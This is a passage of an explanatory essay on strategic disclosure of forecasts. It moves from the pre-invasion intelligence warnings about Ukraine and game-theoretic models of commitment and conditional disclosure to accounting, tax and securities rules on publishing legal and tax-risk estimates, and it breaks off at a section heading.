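In the winter of 2021–22 the United States and Britain publicly forecast the attack on Ukraine that Russia was planning and denying. In November 2021 American officials had privately briefed their allies, and CIA director William Burns had gone to Moscow to say that the United States knew about the preparations. On 3 December *The Washington Post* published an American intelligence assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in 2022.

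The disclosures then became more specific. On 14 January the White House said Russia had placed operatives in eastern Ukraine to stage an attack on its own proxy forces as a pretext for invading. On 22 January the British Foreign Office said Russia wanted to install a friendly government in Kyiv and named a former member of parliament as a possible leader. On 3 February American officials described a plan for a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade.

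U.S. officials hoped that disclosing Russia's plans would deter the 2022 invasion of Ukraine or, failing that, discredit any pretext for it and give allies time to prepare sanctions. They disclosed their conclusions but little of the evidence, because releasing more could have exposed their sources. When a reporter asked for proof of an alleged Russian plot to fake a video as a pretext, the State Department's spokesman replied that his own statement was the declassified information.

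Russia invaded on 24 February, as forecast, despite the attempt at deterrence. Attempts to create a pretext for the invasion went badly. Separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine announced emergency evacuations on 18 February, but journalists found from the video files that the leaders had recorded their appeals two days earlier. Western governments imposed heavy sanctions within days of the invasion, including a freeze on much of the Russian central bank's reserves.

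The warnings also had drawbacks for Ukraine. President Zelensky complained on 28 January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. He later told *The Washington Post* that preparing the public earlier would have cost the country $7 billion a month.

The case shows that a government can publish a specific forecast about an opponent without publishing the evidence for it, and that the opponent may go ahead anyway. It can't show how much the warnings achieved, because the allies might have united just as quickly after the invasion without them, and Putin might have acted earlier, or on a better pretext, if Washington had kept quiet. The two governments have not said which sources they lost. One correct forecast also doesn't show that they were well calibrated, and many American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

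A successful warning would have been hard to recognise. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council on 17 February that he would be relieved if Russia changed course and proved the predictions wrong. If Russia had done so, sceptics would have called the warning a false alarm, and nobody could have proved otherwise.

Biden also disclosed some of his own plans when he said on 8 December that sending American troops to fight in Ukraine was not on the table. This reassured voters and allies who feared a wider war, but Russia also learned that it would not have to fight the United States. Whether that affected Putin's decision is unknown.

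### Disclosing on condition

In 1904, Japan could not prove its strength without exposing its plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) look for a way around this kind of problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. In their example, one country offers to divide a territory, and the other can accept or fight. The second country may have a strong army. Inspectors could confirm this, but they would also discover the country's weak point.

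Suppose the opponent's weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places. A sneak attack on the right one would gain the first country $10, and an attack on the wrong one would cost it $20. While it has to guess, it expects to lose $5 by attacking, so it doesn't. An inspection would reveal the location, and it would then attack. A strong opponent may therefore refuse to admit inspectors. If the first country thinks its opponent is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes an offer that a strong opponent rejects, and they go to war.

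The second country would admit the inspectors if the first were already bound not to use what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that commits the player to actions and disclosures that depend on the other players' devices. Each device discloses its owner's information only to players whose devices commit them to disclose theirs and carry out the agreed bargain. The other players disclose nothing to a player who submits a different device, and they punish that player.

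They prove that players with such devices can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect under the worst punishment. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. Without verification, a bargain must also give each player a reason to tell the truth. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that in some negotiations no efficient bargain can do this.

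Two computer programs could act as the devices by reading and simulating each other. But if each waits to see whether the other will disclose, neither ever finishes. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, using a shared random signal so that all copies do so together. A cheat can exploit this slightly. It gains at most

u·((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

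where u is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, that is about 2% of u.

The harder requirements are practical. Each side must be sure that the program it has read is the one that will act. It must also be able to show its program without revealing its secrets, which might mean storing the two separately. Another possibility is a sealed system in which copies of both agents inspect each other and can send out only what the devices allow. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems currently have the necessary transparency and power to commit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. People can have a neutral expert read both sides' files in confidence, but the devices are meant to remove the need for a trusted third party.

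### Announcing a move in a zero-sum contest

Disclosure helped in these cases because both sides could avoid a wasteful fight. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games*, find that announcing a move can pay even in a zero-sum game. In a General Lotto game, two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins its value. They may divide their forces at random, as long as they stay within budget on average. The stronger player's share of the total value is

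1 − (weaker budget)/(2 × stronger budget).

Suppose the stronger player has 3 units and the weaker has 2. In the ordinary game, the stronger player wins two-thirds of the value on average. If the stronger player first places slightly more than 2 units on a hill worth 70% of the total, where everyone can see them and it can't take them back, the weaker player must openly match that force or withdraw. It doesn't have enough units to match, so it withdraws. The stronger player then has slightly less than 1 unit against 2 and wins about a quarter of the remaining 30%. This raises its total from 66.7% to about 77.5%.

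With these budgets, announcing a move helps only if the hill is worth more than 5/9 of the total. The weaker player never gains by committing first unless the two players value the battlefields differently. In that case it sometimes can, for instance by occupying a place that it badly wants and its opponent hardly cares about, but the contest is then no longer strictly zero-sum.

The stronger player gains because its commitment changes the rules. If the rules stayed the same, the minimax theorem would rule out any gain from openness alone. In the ordinary game, the weaker player could sometimes send more than 2 units to the hill and make up for it at other times. Once the stronger player has committed, the weaker player can no longer do this, and it must also respond openly before the rest of the contest begins.

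The opponent also has to see the commitment clearly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in observing the first move can remove the advantage of moving first. For example, an opponent who is sure where the first player will send its forces will dismiss any contrary observation as an error. The first player could then send them elsewhere without changing the opponent's response, so the opponent has no reason to be sure.

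### When the truth exploits the listener

A last objection concerns fairness. *Exploitative informing*, a philosophy paper that builds on the theory of Bayesian persuasion, argues that someone can exploit a listener without lying or hiding anything. In its example, a company, BigFarm, keeps suing small farms for their land. The judge knows that BigFarm is entitled to the land in 30% of cases, and she rules for it only if she is at least 50% confident that it is entitled, so without further evidence BigFarm always loses.

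BigFarm then offers to run a test in every case and report each result truthfully. The test is positive whenever BigFarm is entitled to the land and in 3/7 of the other cases. Out of 100 cases, 30 rightful claims and 30 wrongful ones test positive. A positive result brings the judge's probability that the claim is rightful to exactly 50%, so BigFarm wins 60 cases, twice as many as it should, even though the judge knows all this in advance.

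The judge makes as many mistakes as before, but she now gives BigFarm 30 farms it doesn't own instead of denying it 30 that it does. By her own standard the information is worth nothing to her, and BigFarm gets the entire benefit. *Exploitative informing* compares this to a person who can split $10 with someone else and offers them a nickel. The other person would gain by accepting, but many people reject such offers as unfair.

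The timing of a truthful disclosure can also hurt someone in a weak position. BigFarm's lawyer earns a fee worth 75 for each case she completes, and each hour of work costs her 1. Four cases in five take 50 hours and the rest take 100, but nobody can tell which at the start. Without further information, she works 50 hours on each case and stops, for an average gain of 10. If BigFarm promises to tell her after 50 hours whether the case is finished, she will also complete the long cases, because another 50 hours will then earn her 75. BigFarm can then cut the fee to 60. She still accepts and finishes every case, but her average gain falls from 10 to zero.

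Good's theorem counts against refusing the test, since free evidence can't lower the judge's expected utility. *Exploitative informing* suggests that she might reasonably care about being manipulated as well as about her verdicts, or that a duty to resist exploitation might not depend on expected utility. It also suggests that she or others could gather their own evidence. The complaint is strongest on behalf of the small farmers, because they never agreed to the arrangement and 30 of them lose land that belongs to them.

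The judge can also protect them by demanding stronger evidence. If she ruled for BigFarm only when she was at least 75% confident, it could win at most 40 cases, 30 of them rightfully. Better still, she could announce that she will ignore every test except one that settles ownership for certain. If such a test exists and BigFarm believes her, BigFarm will run the test, because winning 30 cases is better than winning none.

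## What overseers lose when forecasts are hidden

A manufacturer whose lawyers put its chance of losing a lawsuit at 70% often cannot hide that estimate from the plaintiff without also hiding it from its auditor and shareholders. If the lawyers write nothing down, neither the plaintiff nor the auditor can obtain the estimate. If they send the auditor a frank letter, the plaintiff's lawyers may ask a court for a copy. Anyone, including the plaintiff, can read what the company tells shareholders in its published accounts.

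### Weighing a report against a leak

Overseers may choose to know less because a third party would use the same information to hurt them. Prat (2002), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, calls this the "third-party rationale" for secrecy. Voters tolerate military secrets for this reason, and shareholders may prefer not to hear about an invention their company can't patent.

Suppose an honest estimate of the lawsuit is worth 5 to the manufacturer's shareholders, who can use it to judge the directors, but would cost them 20 if it reached the plaintiff. If p is the chance that reporting leads to a leak, the shareholders should want the report when 20p is less than 5, or when p is below one quarter. At a 10% chance of a leak, the report's net value is 5 − 2 = 3.

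This test treats the report's content as fixed, but the lawyers who write it also know about the 10% chance of a leak and may write "reasonably possible" instead of 70%. Suppose the vaguer report is worth 1 to the shareholders and would cost them 4 if it leaked. Its net value is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, so fear of a leak has cost the shareholders 2.4 even if nothing ever leaks. If a safer channel cut the chance of a leak to 5% and the lawyers went back to writing 70%, the report would be worth 5 − 1, or 4. The safer channel would then be worth 3.4, not the 1 that the simple test gives.

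In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the US Supreme Court protected the papers that lawyers prepare for a case. It reasoned that if opponents could demand those papers, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten."

The directors may also apply the test differently from the shareholders. If an honest estimate would make the directors look careless, they have a reason to exaggerate the danger of a leak, and the shareholders can't easily check.

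Sometimes an overseer doesn't ask for a number because it doesn't know the number exists. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* models an agent that can tell its evaluator about a new measure of how costly its work is. The agent prefers to reveal measures that identify the most costly tasks and conceal measures that identify the least costly ones. For example, a university might tell a government funder how many low-income students it admits, but not how much it expects from private donors. The agent may also prefer to add random noise to a measure it reports, which can benefit both the agent and the evaluator.

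### When watching an expert makes the expert worse

Prat's main result gives overseers a reason to want less information even if nothing can leak. Suppose a pension fund's trustees hire a manager who must decide each year whether the market has changed direction, which is as likely as not. Half of all managers are good. A good manager always notices a change, but has only an even chance of recognizing when nothing has changed. A bad manager has an even chance of being right in either case. Managers don't know which kind they are, and they care only about how able the trustees think they are.

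If the trustees see only whether the manager's decision worked out, he does best to follow his impression, which is right five times in eight. The trustees also learn from the outcome, raising their credence that he is good from 1/2 to 3/5 after a success and lowering it to 1/3 after a failure.

If the trustees could also see the decision, and managers kept following their impressions, the trustees' credence that a manager was good would be as follows.

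| Manager's decision | Market changed | Market carried on as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on a change | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Bet on business as usual | 0 | 1/2 |

If the market changes, a manager who bet on a change looks much better than one who didn't, because only a bad manager misses a real change. If the market doesn't change, he looks no worse. Every manager therefore bets on a change, whatever he has noticed. His decisions are now right only half the time, and the trustees learn nothing about his ability.

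The trustees would do better to promise not to look at his decisions, but that promise is hard to keep. Prat shows that concealment helps most when the decisions would reveal the most about his ability, which is also when the trustees would most want to look afterwards.

Seeing results discourages managers from pretending to have noticed a change, because those who pretend will get worse results than those who really have. The more often trustees observe results, the more safely they can observe decisions too. Prat uses this to explain why freedom-of-information laws usually protect the papers behind a decision from disclosure while officials are still making it.

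A forecaster's action is the probability they state, and the outcome later shows whether it was a good choice. An overseer who reads every forecast may therefore get whichever numbers make the forecasters look clever. This assumes that the overseer can't pay for accuracy and that forecasters care mainly about their reputation for insight. A secure channel wouldn't help, because the forecasters are trying to impress the overseer.

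### One statement, two listeners

The manufacturer could speak to its auditor in private or make one statement that both the auditor and the plaintiff hear. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, work out when listeners can believe each kind of statement if they can't verify it. Suppose the manufacturer knows whether its case is strong or weak. The table shows how much the manufacturer gains when a listener believes the truth instead of the opposite.

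| Company's case | From the auditor | From the plaintiff | From both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Weak | 3 | −5 | −2 |

The company always gains by telling the auditor the truth, perhaps because correcting false accounts later would cost it more. It also always wants the plaintiff to think the company's case is strong. If it speaks to each of them privately, the auditor can therefore believe it but the plaintiff can't. If it speaks to both publicly, a company with a weak case would gain 2 by calling it strong, so neither listener can rely on what it says, a result Farrell and Gibbons call subversion.

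If misleading the auditor about a weak case cost the company 6 instead of 3, it would be honest in public, and even the plaintiff could believe it. This effect is called one-sided discipline. A public statement can also be credible when neither listener could believe a private one. Suppose a company wants the firms that rate its bonds to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't. If the rating matters more to the company when it is profitable, and wages matter more when it isn't, it does better by telling the truth in public.

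A speaker may not want to be believed. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If he tells them, the one passed over will leave, but if he says nothing, both may stay. He might refuse to speak in public, where they could believe him, but gladly encourage each of them in private.

In this model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately will also be honest with both together, because the gains from honesty with each listener add up to a gain overall. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, shows that this can fail when the speaker has three possible types instead of two. It can also fail when the speaker can prove its claims, according to *Lobbying with two audiences*. In the laboratory test reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, adding a second listener changed what speakers revealed as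 the theory predicts, and most departures from the theory faded as players gained experience.

An opponent can also learn by watching how a company treats someone else. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games* (Pahl 2024) studies an informed player who repeatedly plays two zero-sum games against different opponents, with everyone seeing all the moves. One of Pahl's examples combines the payoffs of the oil company and the burglar from the earlier repeated games. The oil company makes $1 million a month from its rival by holding a lottery that moves the rival's credence that the oil is in East from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4. Suppose the company also sends a survey crew to one valley each month, and gains $1 million from a second rival whenever the crew is in the valley with oil and that rival is in the other one.

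The second rival can also see where the company drills, so its credence changes too, and this second game is worth 3/4 × 1/4 of $1 million, or $187,500 a month. It would be worth $250,000 if that credence stayed at 1/2, so the lottery now costs the company $62,500 a month, though it is still worth holding. Pahl finds conditions under which an informed player can avoid such losses completely, and cases where it cannot. A company with several similar lawsuits has the same problem, because the next customer can take a generous settlement as a sign that the company thinks its machine was at fault.

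### Published estimates of legal losses

Accounting rules determine how much investors see of a company's legal forecasts. The American rule, ASC 450, requires a company to record a loss in its accounts if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company must describe it in a note and either estimate the amount or state that it can't. A company that would rather not publish an estimate therefore has a reason to claim that it can't make one, and investors can't tell whether the claim is true.

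Under the international standard, IAS 37, a loss is probable if it is more likely than not. The manufacturer has a 70% chance of losing $10 million, so it would record a loss, normally the most likely amount, which is the full $10 million. Investors would learn that the directors put the chance of losing above 50%, and so would the plaintiff if this was the company's only lawsuit.

IAS 37 lets a company leave out damaging details in "extremely rare cases" where disclosing them would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute. The company must still record the loss, describe the general nature of the dispute, and explain why it left the details out. The exemption protects the company from the plaintiff, but investors have to trust the company's claim that disclosure would do harm. The auditor can look at the evidence for that claim but may be reluctant to challenge it, because the company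 pays the auditor.

The FASB's 2008 proposal would have required American companies to publish the amount of each claim or, if the plaintiff had named no amount, their own estimate of the maximum loss. Companies could have combined lawsuits to hide the details of any one, and in rare cases left out prejudicial information. After companies and their lawyers objected, the FASB issued a new draft in July 2010 that relied more on facts that were already public but dropped the exemption for prejudicial information. That draft also drew hundreds of letters, most of them hostile, and in July 2012 the FASB abandoned the project, so the basic American rule still dates from 1975.

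The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, achieved part of the same aim by enforcing the old rule. In 2010 and 2011 its staff pressed companies to explain why they gave no estimates, and several large banks began to publish a single range of possible losses for all their lawsuits. JPMorgan Chase reported in early 2011 that its legal losses could exceed its reserves by up to $4.5 billion. A plaintiff in one of the bank's thousands of cases could learn almost nothing from that total, but investors could use it to judge the bank's overall risk. Publishing a combined range doesn't protect a company with one big lawsuit.

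### When the overseer is also the opponent

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, is an overseer because it has the right to judge a company's tax return, and an opponent because any extra tax it collects is the company's loss. Companies therefore worry that if they give their auditor and investors an honest estimate of the tax they might owe on doubtful claims, it will help the IRS.

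In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the IRS demanded an accounting firm's papers analysing the tax reserves of its client, the oil company Amerada Hess. These reserves were amounts set aside in the company's accounts for additional tax it might have to pay. A lower court had protected the papers because it feared that clients would otherwise be less frank with their auditors. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that clients would still have to be frank because an auditor who suspected a client of withholding information could not give its accounts a clean opinion. This argument works better for facts than for probability estimates, since an auditor can rarely show that a company's lawyers privately believe something other than what they say.

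In *United States v. Textron* (2009), the IRS sought spreadsheets in which Textron, an industrial company, had listed the doubtful items on its tax return and estimated the percentage chance that the IRS would win each one. A federal appeals court ruled by three votes to two that the IRS could have them, because Textron had prepared them to support its accounts and not for use in a lawsuit. The next year, another appeals court took a different approach in *United States v. Deloitte*, holding that a company does not lose the legal protection for its lawyers' work by showing it to an auditor, because an auditor is not the company's adversary.

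The IRS rarely uses this power. Under its "policy of restraint," it asks for such papers only in unusual circumstances. In 2010 it also agreed, with some exceptions, not to argue that companies had given up legal privilege by showing documents to their auditors. The Tax Adviser (2011) notes that the IRS changed the policy when it introduced a new form for uncertain tax positions.

### How reserves could help a taxpayer

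An uncertain tax position is a claim on a tax return, such as a deduction, that might fail if the tax authority challenged it. Since 2007, an American accounting rule called FIN 48 has required companies to publish their total reserve for such positions. In calculating it, they must assume the authority will examine every position and know all the facts. If a company thinks it has no more than a 50% chance of defending a position in court, it reserves the whole tax saving. Otherwise, it finds the largest amount it has a better than even chance of keeping and reserves the rest.

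Mills, Robinson and Sansing (2008), in *FIN 48 and Tax Compliance*, give three examples, each with a tax saving of $100.

| Position | Chance of keeping $100 | Chance of keeping $60 | Chance of keeping nothing | Average amount kept | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 55% | 25% | 20% | $70 | $0 |
| Intermediate | 20% | 55% | 25% | $53 | $40 |
| Weak | 20% | 25% | 55% | $35 | $100 |

Many companies feared that these reserves would give the IRS a "roadmap" to their weakest claims. Mills and colleagues, who published the final version of their model in 2010, show that some companies should welcome the disclosure. Suppose the three kinds of position are equally common, an audit costs the authority $55, and companies pay a 20% penalty on any tax they have to repay. If the authority can't tell the positions apart, an audit recovers about $57 on average, so it audits all of them. If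 it can see the reserves, it still audits the other two positions but doesn't audit the strong one, because that audit would recover only $36. The company with the strong position then keeps $100, instead of an average of $64 after penalties.

In the general model, the tax authority audits companies with weak positions more often after disclosure, so some of those companies stop making the claim. Mills and colleagues conclude that companies overreacted to FIN 48. But they assume that each company has one uncertain position, deals with one tax authority, and reports its reserves truthfully.

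Companies' behaviour gives some reason to doubt this last assumption. *Pre-Empting Disclosure?* (Blouin, Gleason and colleagues, 2010) found that companies released $4.4 billion of tax reserves after the FASB issued the rule and before they had to adopt it. *Firm and Investor Responses to Uncertain Tax Benefit Disclosure Requirements* (Robinson, 2010) found that the companies with the most to lose from disclosure used their discretion to obscure the information. Judging by share prices, investors penalised companies for disclosing clearly. The rule was supposed to protect those investors, but they apparently worried more about who else would read the disclosures.

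### What companies did when the IRS could see more

The published reserve is one total covering every country and many tax years, so it reveals little to the IRS about any particular claim. In 2010 the IRS therefore introduced Schedule UTP, a confidential form that companies file with their tax returns. As Manlove (2025) explains in *The Effect of Increased Private Tax Disclosure on the Relevance of Reserves*, a company must describe each federal tax position for which it has recorded a reserve, cite the relevant law and rank the positions by size. It must also list positions without a reserve if it expects to go to court over them.

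In the first draft of the form, the IRS also asked for the largest amount of tax at stake in each position and the reasons for doubt. It dropped both requests after companies and accountants objected, according to The Tax Adviser (2010). The final form therefore showed which claims a company doubted, but not how much it doubted them or why.

The form applied at first to companies with audited accounts and assets of at least $100 million, and by 2014 to those with at least $10 million. *Tax Uncertainty and Corporation Compliance* (Rupert, Towery and Duxbury, 2014) reports that only 1,856 of the 12,044 corporations above the first size threshold filed it in 2010. Even among those with public accounts, fewer than a third did. Some of the companies that didn't file had no uncertain positions to report. But because the duty to report usually depended on having a reserve, a company could also avoid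 the form by persuading its auditor that it didn't need a reserve.

Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, examined confidential tax returns. After companies became subject to the form, their reserves fell, but they did not claim fewer tax benefits. The fall came mainly from multinationals and from companies that had previously held large reserves. Towery concludes that some companies changed their accounts to avoid telling the IRS about positions they continued to claim.

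An earlier version of Towery's paper compared large companies, which had to file the form from 2010, with smaller ones that did not yet have to, using 5,121 company-years from 2007 to 2011. Before the form existed, the large companies added more to their reserves each year than the small ones, after allowing for other differences. The form removed about 95% of that gap. If it had discouraged doubtful claims, the large companies should have paid more federal tax relative to the small ones, but they paid less. A Treasury economist who discussed the results asked whether the smaller reserves had distorted the measure of tax paid, and suggested comparing companies just above and just below the $100 million threshold.

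*Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?* examined 2008 to 2013 and also found that companies reported smaller uncertain benefits while the rate of tax they paid in cash did not change.

Investors may still have gained. Manlove argues that the earlier reserves were too large, since only 24% to 48% of them ended in payments to tax authorities. After the form came in, that share rose by 21% to 28% of its average level, and Manlove finds no sign that companies began to reserve too little. But a company can also raise this share by dropping its reserve for a doubtful claim that the authority never discovers. FIN 48 requires that reserve, even though the claim never leads to a payment, because companies must assume that the authority will find out. The higher share therefore means that reserves predict payments better, which is useful to investors, but companies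 may not be reporting their doubts more honestly.

The IRS seems to have gained less than it wanted. In 2018 the Treasury's inspectors reported that the form "does not contain sufficient information to be useful in compliance efforts". Since the 2022 tax year, companies have also had to list the line of the tax return that each position affects and the amount on that line. According to Strategic Finance's *Reactions to Schedule UTP*, the IRS uses statistical models to flag companies that report no uncertain positions.

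### Separate channels to the overseer

When the overseer and the opponent are different parties, a forecaster can report to the overseer through a channel the opponent can't read. Bank supervisors in the United States rely on such channels. Banks show government examiners their internal loss estimates, and the law bars the banks from publishing the examiners' ratings and warnings, so a bank can admit to a serious weakness without frightening its depositors.

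These channels sometimes leak. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's electronic filing system and read companies' earnings announcements before their release. The SEC later charged a group of traders with using at least 157 of those announcements to make $4.1 million. An overseer that collects forecasts from many companies is a more attractive target than any one of them, so a company's own precautions may not protect it.

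Secrecy can also protect an overseer that neglects its job or has been captured, meaning that it has come to serve the industry it regulates. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough, though the review did not show that the bank had captured them. Depositors and investors could not see the findings, so they could not press anyone to act on them.

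Legislatures use closed committees for military and intelligence matters, but the members may learn secrets without being able to judge them. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a secret briefing on a surveillance programme. He then wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate the programme because the rules prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. The government had informed him, but he could provide little oversight.

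Overseers have even more trouble checking whether the secrecy is necessary. After three civilians died in a 1948 military aircraft crash in Georgia, their widows asked for the accident report. The government replied that releasing it would endanger national security, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The families obtained a copy about fifty years later. It described maintenance failures, and they argued that it contained no military secrets. The courts refused to reopen the case, partly because details that look harmless now might have been sensitive then. A judge could have settled the question in 1953 by reading the report in private.

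California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI companies to disclose some safety information publicly and some confidentially. The largest developers must regularly send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and those summaries are exempt from the state's open-records law. Developers must also publish safety documents, but they may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require them to send the full text to the state office, so the office cannot routinely check whether a redaction was justified.

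## Rules for publishing, delaying and correcting forecasts

Few laws govern when forecasters publish a probability. Lawyers, listed companies, central banks and weather services instead follow their own fields' rules on false statements, silence, revision and delay. These rules determine, sometimes by accident, what an opponent and an overseer can learn and how soon.

### What a negotiator may say

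When the hotel with the leaking roof sends a lawyer to bargain with the builder, professional rules limit what she can tell him. Most American states base these rules on the American Bar Association's (ABA) model, whose Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. According to an official comment, which PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* quotes, negotiators by convention don't ordinarily treat estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. The lawyer may therefore say that the hotel will never take less than $80,000 even if it would take $45,000.

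The comment doesn't mention probabilities, but "We have an 80% chance of winning" is probably an estimate of value, because a legal claim is worth roughly the amount at stake multiplied by the chance of winning. "Our expert has tested the tiles" is a statement of fact, and the lawyer may not say it if no expert has tested them. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* draws a similar line at specific false claims that someone could check, such as a misstated cost or evidence that doesn't exist.

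Lawyers have more freedom to stay silent. Under the comments in Kansas Courts' *Transactions with Persons other than Clients*, a lawyer generally has no duty to inform an opposing person of relevant facts. But a partly true, misleading statement can still count as a misrepresentation, according to the comments published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes. An article from the State Bar of Arizona describes a lawyer who learns from a recent prognosis that her injured client won't need some expensive medical care. She may not claim that he will need it, but it is unclear whether she may keep quiet while the other side bargains on that assumption. A lawyer owes more to a court than to an opponent, since she must also correct any false statement of material fact she has made to the court.

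This rule does little harm to a builder who knows about it, because he can ignore the 80% and rely on the statements about tiles and experts. A builder who has no lawyer and has never heard of the rule may believe the 80% and pay too much.

### Opinions and silence in securities law

Companies that sell shares to the public can't rely on the negotiators' convention. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its share-offering documents that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The US government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued Omnicare. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an opinion in such documents isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains.

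Suppose the manufacturer in the fire case wrote "we believe we will probably win" in the documents for a share offering and then lost. Investors would need more than the verdict to win a lawsuit. They could succeed by proving that the directors privately expected to lose, or that the opinion came with a false supporting fact, such as a safety test that never took place. Cleary Gottlieb's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability* (2015) explains that a company can also be liable for a sincere opinion if it leaves out facts about the basis for that opinion and the omission misleads a reasonable investor. One of the Court's examples was a company that calls its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

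This last route is a problem for a forecaster with an opponent. To make its opinion safe, the manufacturer may have to add that its own lawyers disagree or that it hasn't yet read the engineers' emails. Investors need to know that, but the plaintiff can read it too. The manufacturer could avoid the problem by giving no opinion.

In 2024, the US Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab* that private investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main American rule against securities fraud. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored No. 6 fuel oil, a heavy fuel whose market was about to shrink because of new international limits on sulphur. Investors complained that Macquarie hadn't told them how much of the subsidiary's business depended on this fuel, although an SEC rule called Item 303 requires companies to disclose known trends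 of this kind. Investors can still sue over half-truths. JD Supra's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* defines a half-truth, in the Court's words, as a statement that tells "the truth only so far as it goes". The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he has eaten a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

A manufacturer that never mentions its lawsuit is safer from private claims under this rule than one that writes "we face some ordinary litigation". But Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* notes that the SEC can still act against a company that omits something its rules require, and that investors can sue over some omissions in share-offering documents. Investors who don't know about a lawsuit can't draw conclusions from the company's silence, so they depend heavily on the SEC to notice the omission.

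### Wrong when made, or overtaken by events

Suppose the manufacturer tells investors in March that it has found no written warning about the fire risk and puts its chance of losing at 30%. In April it discovers that a warning was already in its files in March. In June a former engineer agrees to testify for the plaintiff, and the directors raise their estimate to 60%. The April discovery shows that part of the March statement was false when the company made it, which creates a duty to correct it. The engineer agreed to testify after the statement was made, which raises the question of whether the company also has a duty to update it.

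American courts agree more about the duty to correct past statements than about the duty to update forecasts. In a 1995 case about Cummins, an engine maker, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, held that a company need not update a forecast that was reasonable when made. A company must correct a statement about past facts if it later discovers that the statement was false when made, according to LexPlug's *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Co*. In a later opinion, reprinted by Open Casebook, the same court wrote, "We do not have a system of continuous disclosure," and said that companies may keep silent about good and bad news unless a law requires them to speak.

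In 1993 the Second Circuit, in New York, held that a company may have to update a statement that later events have made misleading. Time Warner had announced that it was looking for partners to help with its debts, but it was also considering a sale of new shares on terms that could hurt existing shareholders. The court let part of the investors' lawsuit go ahead. The Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, took a position in between. It held in 1997 that an ordinary earnings forecast creates no duty to update, as Casebriefs' *In re Burlington Coat Factory Securities Litigation* reports, but left room for such a duty when a company's plans change fundamentally. The split matters less in practice because courts have usually hesitated to hold companies liable under either the duty to correct or the duty to update, according to Akin Gump's *The Duties to Correct and Update*.

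The distinction between updating and correcting is hard to apply to a bare probability. A company updates a forecast when it takes account of new evidence, and corrects one when it fixes the evidence or prior it started from. Neither a lost trial nor a new witness shows that 30% was wrong in March. It was wrong only if the directors didn't believe it or had no reasonable basis for it. Outsiders who see only 30% in March and 60% in June can't tell whether the company has updated its forecast or corrected it.

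A duty to update promptly would also help the plaintiff, who could raise its demand in the week the forecast went up. Without the duty, people who buy shares in July may pay a price that still reflects the 30%. They are protected by rules that require listed companies to file reports every quarter and bar directors from trading on important information they haven't disclosed. A company that is free to choose may publish updates when the news is good and withhold them when it is bad. Investors who understand this should trust a forecast less the longer it goes without a revision.

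Congress tried to encourage companies to publish forecasts by passing the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995. The act's safe harbour protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they label them as such and include meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A forecast without such warnings is still protected unless investors prove that the company knew it was false. Several appeals courts treat these two protections as alternatives, so good warnings can protect even a forecast the company didn't believe. The act itself creates no duty to update a forecast.

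Investors in the exercise-bike company Peloton challenged eighteen of its statements about demand and inventory. The trial judge found that the safe harbour protected eight of them (Second Circuit, 2025). The manufacturer could use the same protection for a forecast of next year's sales, but not for the estimate of legal losses in its accounts, because the act excludes financial statements prepared under the accounting rules. The safe harbour also does not prevent the SEC from bringing its own case.

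### A dated record of every revision

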